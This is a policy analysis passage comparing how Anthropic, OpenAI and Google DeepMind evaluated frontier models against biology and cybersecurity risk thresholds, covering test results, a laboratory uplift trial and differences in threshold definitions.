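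| Date | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed | No formal threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as crossed | Below High |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning reached; cannot rule out the CCL | Early warning reached; CCL not reached |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Treated as crossed | Below High |
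| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Early warning not reached | Early warning reached; CCL not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as crossed | Treated as crossed |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early warning not reached | Early warning reached; CCL not reached |

The two Codex models are versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI built for programming.

### OpenAI: one low score was enough

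OpenAI defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, where it did about as well as o3 and o4-mini. It also ran the model through two cyber-range scenarios, one imitating a small online shop with five linked systems and the other designed to be easier, with only two machines. No model solved either scenario unaided or when given a rough plan. In the shop scenario, unaided models found two servers and then mostly stalled. With hints they reliably obtained a login but still stopped well short of the goal.

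OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent's cybersecurity capability was comparable to o3's and below High. In biology, it had also found only an incremental improvement on earlier models, but argued that small improvements add up. It treated the two differently because it thought the earlier models were close to High in biology, whereas in cybersecurity none of them could finish even the easy scenario without being given part of the solution.

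OpenAI ran the shop scenario 30 times in each configuration. Thirty straight failures are good evidence that a model can't succeed reliably, but they don't rule out occasional success. A model that succeeded on 10% of attempts would still fail all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

GPT-5 had failed all four whole-task scenarios for which OpenAI reported its results. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed those four, including the online shop, and two new ones. It partly solved another and failed only the most sophisticated. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a long task after its working memory fills up. The new model was better at sustained work, which is a large part of the difference between a whole attack and a single exercise.

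OpenAI still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold. The company had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently. It tested discovery with capture-the-flag challenges, automation with the cyber range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. Doing well on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The model fell short on the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench.

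So success on whole tasks wasn't enough for a High rating either, because a low score on any one of the three tests could keep a model below that level. That makes each test a rule-out evaluation in Anthropic's sense. In biology, OpenAI did nearly the opposite, treating ChatGPT agent as High even though it scored below the median expert on the open-ended protocol questions.

Requiring a pass on every test has a cost. Suppose a model really does have High capability, and each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting it. All three will detect it only about half the time:

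0.8³ ≈ 0.51

OpenAI would argue that an attack needs all three skills, so a model that lacks one can't carry it out. That is true if the model works alone, but a competent human attacker might supply the missing skill.

The outside evidence in November supported OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High capability in cybersecurity. Irregular found that the model was similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker and solved none of its six hard challenges. But Irregular could not make full use of compaction, which OpenAI credited for the model's improvement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High classification and asked for harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards.

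### Google DeepMind: a harder set of challenges takes over

In August 2025 Google DeepMind had two critical capability levels (CCLs) for cybersecurity. The first covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security. The second, Cyber Uplift Level 1, covered models that could help with high-impact attacks enough to reduce their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

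Google DeepMind measured uplift with its "key skills" benchmark, a set of 48 capture-the-flag challenges that cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 17 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced professional. Deep Think met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. The company judged that Deep Think had not reached the CCL because the model struggled with the harder challenges, which the company described as representative of real-world scenarios.

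In August, then, the hard single-skill challenges were the evidence that the model was below the CCL. In November Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, and they could no longer serve that purpose. (It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.)

Google DeepMind had anticipated this. With the same outside firm, it had built 13 new challenges, each simulating a full attack with several stages that the model must complete in order. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, writing that "preliminary results" from the new set "confirm" this. "Confirm" is a strong word for preliminary results, and the company said it hoped to publish more detail later.

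Some of the rise from 4 to 11 comes from changes in the testing. Gemini 3 Pro had more steps per attempt, extra tools including web search, and 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with Deep Think's 50 on the hard ones. The November report lists 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google DeepMind warns that its results are not strictly comparable across models. Still, going from 6 to 11 is a large increase on tasks of professional difficulty.

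Google DeepMind had a good reason to replace the test with a harder one after a model passed it, because an exercise in a single skill was always a poor stand-in for an attack. The change can still look suspicious, since the verdict stayed the same. Google DeepMind also didn't say how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL. And a score of zero doesn't show that the model is as far below the threshold as it seems. If Gemini 3 Pro could solve a fifth of all challenges like these, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

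The company's way of thinking about cost helps to explain why it gives whole attacks so much weight. Imagine an attack with seven equally expensive stages, and a model that does six of them for nothing. The attacker still has to pay for the seventh, so the total cost falls sevenfold, which is short of the tenfold reduction in the August definition. In general, if the model removes a share *p* of the cost, the cost falls by a factor of

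1 / (1 − *p*)

and reaching ten requires *p* to be at least 90%. A model can be excellent at most of the component skills and still leave an attacker with most of the difficulty if the stage it can't do is the expensive one.

But a pass-or-fail score hides partial progress. By the same arithmetic, a model that did half the work in every one of the 13 challenges would score zero and still halve an attacker's costs. OpenAI published how far its models got through each range scenario. Google DeepMind didn't do this for the new challenges, though its outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks. By November the company had reworded the CCL to mean enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", with no figure for cost, so whether halving costs would be enough is now a matter of judgement.

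The test also does not match the threshold, because the CCL is about uplift and the 13 challenges measure what the model does alone. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged this limit in its older tests of autonomous hacking.

### Anthropic: no cyber threshold to cross

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal capability threshold for cybersecurity in 2025, so it named no cyber result that would have required ASL-3. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4 against named thresholds for weapons and for autonomous AI research. It also tested the model's hacking skills and concluded that they were not catastrophically risky. The addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 lists separate tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 under biology, but only a summary of results under cybersecurity.

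Anthropic's record therefore can't show how the company would have interpreted a cyber gap with a threshold at stake. Its ASL-3 decision on Opus 4 was about weapons alone. "ASL-3" and "High" are not comparable as overall danger ratings, because Anthropic's label covered fewer kinds of risk.

### Why a failed attack was more reassuring than a failed plan

The way the tests are scored is part of the explanation. In a cyber range, a program can check whether the model retrieved the hidden data, so no grader has to decide whether a plan that earned 63% would have worked. The test also takes place on computers, as a real attack would, while a written biology plan is only a proxy for laboratory work. And because automatic scoring takes little effort, a developer can run dozens of attempts, whereas Anthropic's planning trial had eight to ten people in each group.

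It also matters whether a test is easier or harder than reality. OpenAI notes that its cyber range has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. A model that fails there would probably fail on a real network too, so its failure is strong evidence. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to biology. Every participant in Anthropic's trial had at least one critical failure, even though the exercise left out laboratory work, and Anthropic didn't treat those failures as ruling out the risk from Opus 4. The trial was harder than reality in one way, because participants had at most two days, whereas a real attacker could take months and ask for corrections.

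The ease of retrying should have made developers less willing to rely on failed cyber tests. A model that broke into one network in 50 would be useful to a criminal with 1,000 targets, who could expect about 20 successes. OpenAI argues that severe attacks require consistency, partly because repeated failures can alert defenders. This is persuasive for a long espionage campaign against a well-guarded organisation, but less so for attacks on many small targets. However, OpenAI's High threshold is meant to capture sustained operations with large effects, such as espionage or disruption on a national scale, and not opportunistic crime of that kind.

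Developers probably treated biology and cybersecurity differently more because of the worst-case harm than because of any feature of the tests. An engineered pathogen could spread beyond anyone's control, whereas the damage from most cyberattacks is limited to the targeted systems and the people who depend on them. Engineers can also often repair those systems. A developer that wrongly clears a model therefore risks more in biology and has reason to demand stronger evidence there. However, Google DeepMind's examples of a high-impact cyberattack include large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure, which could kill people.

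The threat models differ as well. In biology, OpenAI worries about a novice and Google DeepMind, in August, worried about an attacker with few resources. Such a person can do the physical work and has time and persistence, so a model can be dangerous by supplying what they lack, even if it can't finish the task itself. OpenAI's cyber threshold is mostly about automation, so a model that can't complete an attack on a practice network lacks roughly the capability the threshold describes. This difference explains OpenAI's verdict on ChatGPT agent better than it explains Google DeepMind's verdict, because Google DeepMind's cyber CCL is also about helping people, and a score of 0 out of 13 doesn't settle how much the model would help an attacker.

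Finally, a precautionary designation would disrupt more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology. Security staff look for the same weaknesses as attackers, and OpenAI observes that defensive and offensive work often look very similar. Filters on vulnerability research would therefore hinder many of the people who keep networks safe, whereas filters on a narrow range of virology inconvenience only a few specialists. This is a reason to want better evidence before applying the label, though it has no bearing on how capable a model is.

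### The verdicts of 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. Its reasoning was now the same as in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the capability, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests.

The model's lead over its predecessor was uneven. OpenAI had described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High.

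| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High. It measures consistency with CVE-Bench, so the pass mark seems to have been between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so that three-point gap amounts to about three of 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. The cyber-range result is more convincing, although OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if just one of 16 trials succeeds.

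Irregular saw less of a change, describing GPT-5.3-Codex in its *Model Evaluation* as materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the test on which Meta's Muse Spark also scored close to zero. It often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of the task between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular called the High label "a conservative deployment posture".

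In tests of whether it could carry out a whole attack, GPT-5.3-Codex passed four-fifths of OpenAI's scenarios and none of Irregular's harder ones. OpenAI could have kept the model below High if it had relied on the harder test, as Google DeepMind did in November with its 13 new challenges. It gave more weight to its own scenarios, and so reached a more cautious verdict than Google DeepMind did from a similar gap between easier and harder tests.

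In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His wording was less careful than the system card's, which says only that OpenAI could not rule this out.

Because of the label, people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them, and OpenAI could route some high-risk requests to a less capable model. Anyone logged in had access by default, a lighter restriction than OpenAI placed on biology.

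That month, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but was still below the CCL. It gave no scores on either set of challenges, so readers can't tell whether the new model had solved any of the 13. With the cost of computation taken into account, the model performed considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it. In biology, the company concentrated on Deep Think mode because it wanted to test the most capable version. In cybersecurity it also considered cost, because the harm it is trying to measure is cheaper attacks.

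Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least the fourth Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold without reaching the CCL, after Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. These repeated alerts may mean that the alert threshold is too low, or that the company has raised its standard for the CCL as its tests have become harder. Readers can't tell which from the published results.

Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills. According to *Section 3*, an outsider's summary of the cyber chapter in its system card, the model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working demonstrations of how to exploit them, with little human direction.

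In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the level above High. *Path to Astra*, published in September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. That was seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High and fourteen months after it placed ChatGPT agent below High. The models are different, so the later rating is not evidence that the earlier one was wrong, but it shows how quickly a correct "below High" rating can go out of date. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

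## Did the developers have different evidence?

The simplest explanation for the different verdicts is that the companies had different evidence. Anthropic used graded attack plans, OpenAI used reports from outside virologists, and Google DeepMind used specialists' comparisons of Gemini with web searches. By November, Google DeepMind also had early results from a laboratory trial that had not finished when the other two companies made their decisions earlier that year. If that trial suggested that models hardly help novices, a company deciding in November had good reason to be less concerned than one deciding in May.

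The table sorts the published biological evidence by type.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4, May | ChatGPT agent, July | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | Gemini 3 Pro, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests | Virology, LAB-Bench | Virology, tacit knowledge | Virology, LAB-Bench, hazardous knowledge | Three outside sets, including virology and LAB-Bench |
| Open-ended questions | Weapons knowledge, creative biology | Laboratory protocols, long-form questions | Written questions graded by specialists | Written questions |
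| Agentic tasks | Long-form virology, DNA design | Three tasks run by SecureBio | None described | None described |
| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte, three days | Seven experts, SecureBio virologists, Signature Science | 15 experts | Experts with a written web baseline |
| Human trials | Planning trial, safeguards off | Novice quizzes, safeguards on | None described | Early results of an outside laboratory trial |
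| Outside evaluators | Several, quoted briefly | SecureBio | Unnamed groups, interim results | Unnamed groups |

In August, Google DeepMind described no agentic tasks or human trials, which were the clearest gaps in the evidence. The lack of agentic results may matter. *ChatGPT agent*, the web version of OpenAI's system card, reports a near-perfect record on a routine DNA-design task and partial success on a task about obtaining a pathogen, where the agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether Deep Think would have done the same.

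But in August, Google DeepMind also couldn't rule out that its model had reached the company's threshold. It became worried without a human trial or an agentic test, so the lack of those tests doesn't explain a less worried conclusion.

### One virology test, three ways to beat the experts

All three companies used SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, so their results on it should be the easiest to compare. According to *Latest from the FMF*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the Forum supported the test's development, and the test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images.

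Ho and Berg explain that SecureBio designed the questions to work in several formats. A model may have to pick the one right answer, mark every true statement in a list, or answer in its own words. The companies chose different formats and compared the scores with different baselines.

| Developer | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mark every true statement and no false one | Expert virologists in their own specialities, 22.1% |
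| OpenAI | 350 held-out questions | Average human score, 40% |
| Google DeepMind | Pick the one right answer | Earlier Gemini models |

The select-all format produces low scores even for people who know a great deal. Suppose each question lists five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

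which is about what the virologists scored. If a model judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, it gets 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, close to the best score by any model when Ho and Berg wrote. The model has doubled the experts' score, but in this example it gets 85 statements in 100 right and they get 74.

In a single-choice question with four options, by contrast, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Guessing would therefore beat the experts' average of 22.1% on the select-all version, so that average can't serve as a baseline for the single-choice version. The same score also means something very different on Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions. A score of 42% is almost twice the expert average on Anthropic's and two points above the human average on OpenAI's.

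These differences change how alarming a score looks, but they don't explain the companies' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten Anthropic's experts, and GPT-4o had already beaten OpenAI's human average, yet both companies had judged those models to be below their thresholds. Ho and Berg report that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the harder, select-all version, about twice the experts' 22.1%. So OpenAI's models would have looked at least as worrying on that version as they did on OpenAI's own.

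### What scores can settle, and who had tested people

Ho and Berg counted the kinds of biological tests that companies reported in the spring of 2025. Four of Anthropic's ten tests for Claude Opus 4 used closed questions that a program can grade, as did two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can easily compare only the results of such questions across companies and over time. Ho and Berg point out that without them, nobody can say how o4-mini, which was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

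Ho and Berg also argue, in effect, that these tests can only rule out dangerous capabilities, because a good score is "highly ambiguous". They make a partial exception for the virology test, because its questions are hard and draw on practical know-how, but they still doubt that a high score on multiple-choice questions means a model would give an amateur real help.

By that reasoning, Google DeepMind, which had the highest share of closed questions in the spring, should have found it hardest to rule anything out once its models began to pass them. Yet it was the company that ruled the threshold out in November. It could do so because it had since added written questions and red-teaming, and it relied on those.

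Developers had much less direct evidence from studies of people. In its July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with one human uplift trial in biology and the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with none. That count slightly understates OpenAI's work. OpenAI published its quiz study of novices that month, and its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an earlier human study with GPT-4. But the quiz study used the product with its safeguards in place, and GPT-4 was two years old by then.

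Unlike the other developers, Anthropic had a trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. It could also compare that result with a 2023 experiment of similar design, which had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic attributed the change to better models, which it thought were "showing clearer warning signs".

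This trial is the best support for the idea that evidence determined the developers' conclusions, but it covers only one company. OpenAI had no such trial and applied similar safeguards eight weeks later.

A newer study suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have found uplift on written biology questions if they had looked for it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered such questions on a computer, some with access to several models. Those with the models were roughly four times as accurate as those without.

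### Independent tests on one scale

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 using its own tests, so its results can be compared across systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that biologists with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended questions, while the best models of 2025 scored roughly 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the experts scored 44%. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than that in relative terms, and every leading model the institute tested beat the experts.

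If every leading model passes expert level, it is hard to argue that one company was less concerned because its model fell below that level. The institute, too, found that models did better on the parts of a task than on the whole task. They could retrieve the pieces for a DNA design but struggled to finish the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

The institute also tested people. Non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rose by a factor smaller than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

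The institute doesn't name the models and warns against using its report to compare developers, so its results can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro helped novices less than Claude Opus 4 did. They show that the leading models had strong component scores and that people could use the models to write better plans, but not how those people would do in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers had tried to answer that question before, but only in small pilots. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another, in which people with no laboratory experience used either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1.

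*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial, with 153 people recruited around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. A computer randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. Beforehand, everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

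The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three formed its core because together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

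| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate alone (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. Five people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four people with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it.

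That width comes from having only nine successes. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's instead of lower.

The successes were also concentrated in a few people. If success at each core task had been independent of the others, the rates in the table would imply that about 2.0% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group completed all three. The real figures were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. But the main result still depended heavily on a few people who did well at everything, so it is less informative about the typical novice.

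Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis after seeing the data, which pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in 1,000 such novices would complete the core tasks without models, this implies that about 87 would with them, with an interval from about 46 to 155.

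People with models also got further before failing. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Their success rate was lower than the internet group's only on DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

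### The same result, read two ways

These results can be read as reassuring, because models that beat specialists on written tests did not detectably improve novices' performance in the laboratory, even without classifiers blocking their answers. The most likely uplift was modest, and the top of the interval, 2.62, is just below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift in its planning trial. Anthropic chose that limit for scores on a written plan, so it may not carry over to success rates in a laboratory. The laboratory trial also made the task easier for novices in one respect, by supplying the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

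The result was also lower than experts had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, including virologists, biosecurity specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

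On the other reading, the trial was too small to settle much. The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, which would have made a difference easier to detect. At the rates they got, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and the pattern across the 22 steps suggests there was a small one.

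A determined person might also do better than these participants did. Attackers could take months instead of eight weeks. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of a failing experiment. In the AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link. Neither finding shows that using a model more causes success, since keener people may both use models more and be more likely to succeed.

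Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for hands-on know-how as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemistry to make an explosive. A security assessment has to account for people like him, and an average across 77 students doesn't show what one determined person could do. But a single case can't show how many others would succeed, or whether a model would have helped them.

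Participants did the steps as separate tasks and never joined them into one project, so even this trial was not a full end-to-end test, and both readings have to allow for that. Hong and colleagues caution that the trial may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk". Ho and Berg had warned in June 2025, before the trial began, that such studies might exaggerate uplift by supplying the infrastructure or understate it by being too short.

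I think "modest uplift, size uncertain" is the fairest summary.

Given the trial's results, a very large effect on average novices in mid-2025 is unlikely. The results are much less informative about a 1.5-fold or twofold effect, which might still matter when the possible harm is a pandemic.

### What the companies did with it

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro cites early results from the same trial, which it attributes to Panoplia Laboratories. Active Site used to be called Panoplia, as one of the trial's authors confirms in a post for METR (2026). The other details also match, including the funding from the Frontier Model Forum, the internet-only control group and the use of Gemini 2.5 models.

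The dates are consistent with new evidence having changed Google DeepMind's view. The trial ended on 22 August, three weeks after Deep Think went on sale and about three months before the company published its new assessment. Google DeepMind called the results "a useful signal" and listed the trial among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not add to expected harm on a severe scale.

But the trial was better evidence about the models of Google DeepMind's competitors than about the Gemini models assessed in the November report. Participants had Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the models added during the trial, but not Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. The trial can't separate the effects of individual models, because participants could switch freely between them. If this result were enough to rule out that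 a model had reached a threshold, it should have helped Anthropic to clear Claude Opus 4 at least as much as it helped Google DeepMind to clear Gemini.

Anthropic had co-sponsored the trial and said in September 2025 that the results would be important to its assessment of risk. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the risk that small groups would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It kept ASL-3 protections on its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also wrote that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. By that standard, an estimate of 1.4 times does not show that the risk is acceptable. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that Anthropic now treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic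 technical training.

In September 2026, Anthropic described its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 as having been "well below the threshold" for helping with dangerous research, the radio station WDBO reported. That assessment was about sophisticated users, so it did not reverse Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, which was about novices.

OpenAI had chosen not to wait for laboratory results, and wrote in June 2025 that it was "preparing and implementing mitigations now". In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reported that a life-sciences model had met the company's threshold for High capability. The METR post defends acting early because good safeguards take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial finds danger will be late. It also suggests running such trials about twice a year, since four new leading models came out while this trial was under way.

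The later verdicts concern newer and more capable models, so they don't prove that the companies disagreed about the trial. Parry and colleagues tested the effect of shared evidence more cleanly, by showing the results to 65 of their forecasters and asking them again about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed.

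Different evidence can therefore explain part of Google DeepMind's change between August and November, because by November it had a laboratory result and a better baseline for its red-teaming. It explains much less of the difference between the three companies' conclusions. Their component tests produced similar warning signs, and the best evidence from human participants covered all three companies' models. A likely uplift of 1.4 times, with 2.6 still possible, can't be placed above or below a threshold until someone decides how much uplift the threshold allows.

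## Do the threshold definitions explain the difference?

In 2025, none of the three developers had defined how much uplift its threshold allowed, at least not in a form outsiders could apply. Each described its biological threshold in a sentence or two, and the descriptions differed on who the attacker is, what the model's help is compared with, how much help counts, and what the help has to lead to. Two companies could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

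### The wording in force in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, and OpenAI's definition dates from 15 April. Google DeepMind (2025) published one definition in February, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced that with another on 22 September.

| | Anthropic, May | OpenAI, April | Google DeepMind, February | Google DeepMind, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
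| Who gets help | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "A low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| How much help | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase in ability" | "Uplift" |
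| Towards what | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

(The baseline in the February column comes from the August model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.)

The most obvious difference between the definitions, their baselines, hardly matters in practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare the model with a world without chatbots, while Anthropic compares it with "2023-level online resources." An attacker with those resources might have had some help from ChatGPT, which would make the measured uplift smaller. But the 2023 planning experiment, which Anthropic used as the point of comparison for its own trial, found no significant benefit from the models of that time, so an early chatbot would have shifted the baseline very little.

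The control groups in Anthropic's and OpenAI's human studies had no chatbot, but nobody can give participants the internet of 2021 or 2023. Anthropic concedes that its comparison is hard to make in practice. It chose a fixed baseline year anyway because it wanted to know how much risk current models had created since then.

The definitions differ more in the attackers they describe. Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker by knowledge, and Google DeepMind by resources. A virologist with no money is low-resourced but not a novice. The members of a wealthy cult who have only undergraduate degrees are novices but not low-resourced, and they fit Anthropic's definition, which assumes funding and up to a year of time. Google DeepMind doesn't define "low" or "medium", but its September wording probably covers the cult, and its February wording may not have. In this respect, the September wording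 made Google DeepMind's threshold easier to reach and closer to Anthropic's.

No company quantifies the amount of help in its threshold definition. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, which it plans to share with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

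AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold in biology as unclear. The verb "enables" leaves room for argument. It could mean that the model has to turn a novice who would fail into one who would succeed, or only that it has to make success more likely. Partial help counts only under the second reading.

Anthropic's policy is similarly unclear, because the wording is "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in the appendix but "create/obtain and deploy" in the summary table. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the weapon. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe".

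### One model under four definitions

Suppose an attacker must obtain what a weapon requires, produce the weapon and deploy it, and has a 10% chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a model raises the chance at the first stage to 60% and is useless at the other two. The chance of success becomes

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6%

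The model has improved one stage by 50 percentage points and made the whole attack six times as likely. It has also added only half a percentage point to the chance of success, and the attacker still fails 994 times in 1,000. Each definition picks out a different part of that description:

- Anthropic, by the wording in its appendix: crossed, because the model helps significantly with obtaining the weapon.
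- OpenAI: arguable. The chance of creating the weapon rises from 1% to 6%, but 94 novices in 100 still fail.
- Google DeepMind, February: arguable. A sixfold rise is a substantial increase in ability, but half a percentage point may not be.
- Google DeepMind, September: impossible to say without knowing how many people would try and how much harm one success would do.

This example is the best argument that definitions explain the verdicts, because nobody in it disagrees about what the model can do. It also fits the gap between component and end-to-end results, since a model that is excellent at some stages and poor at others is the kind that these definitions classify differently.

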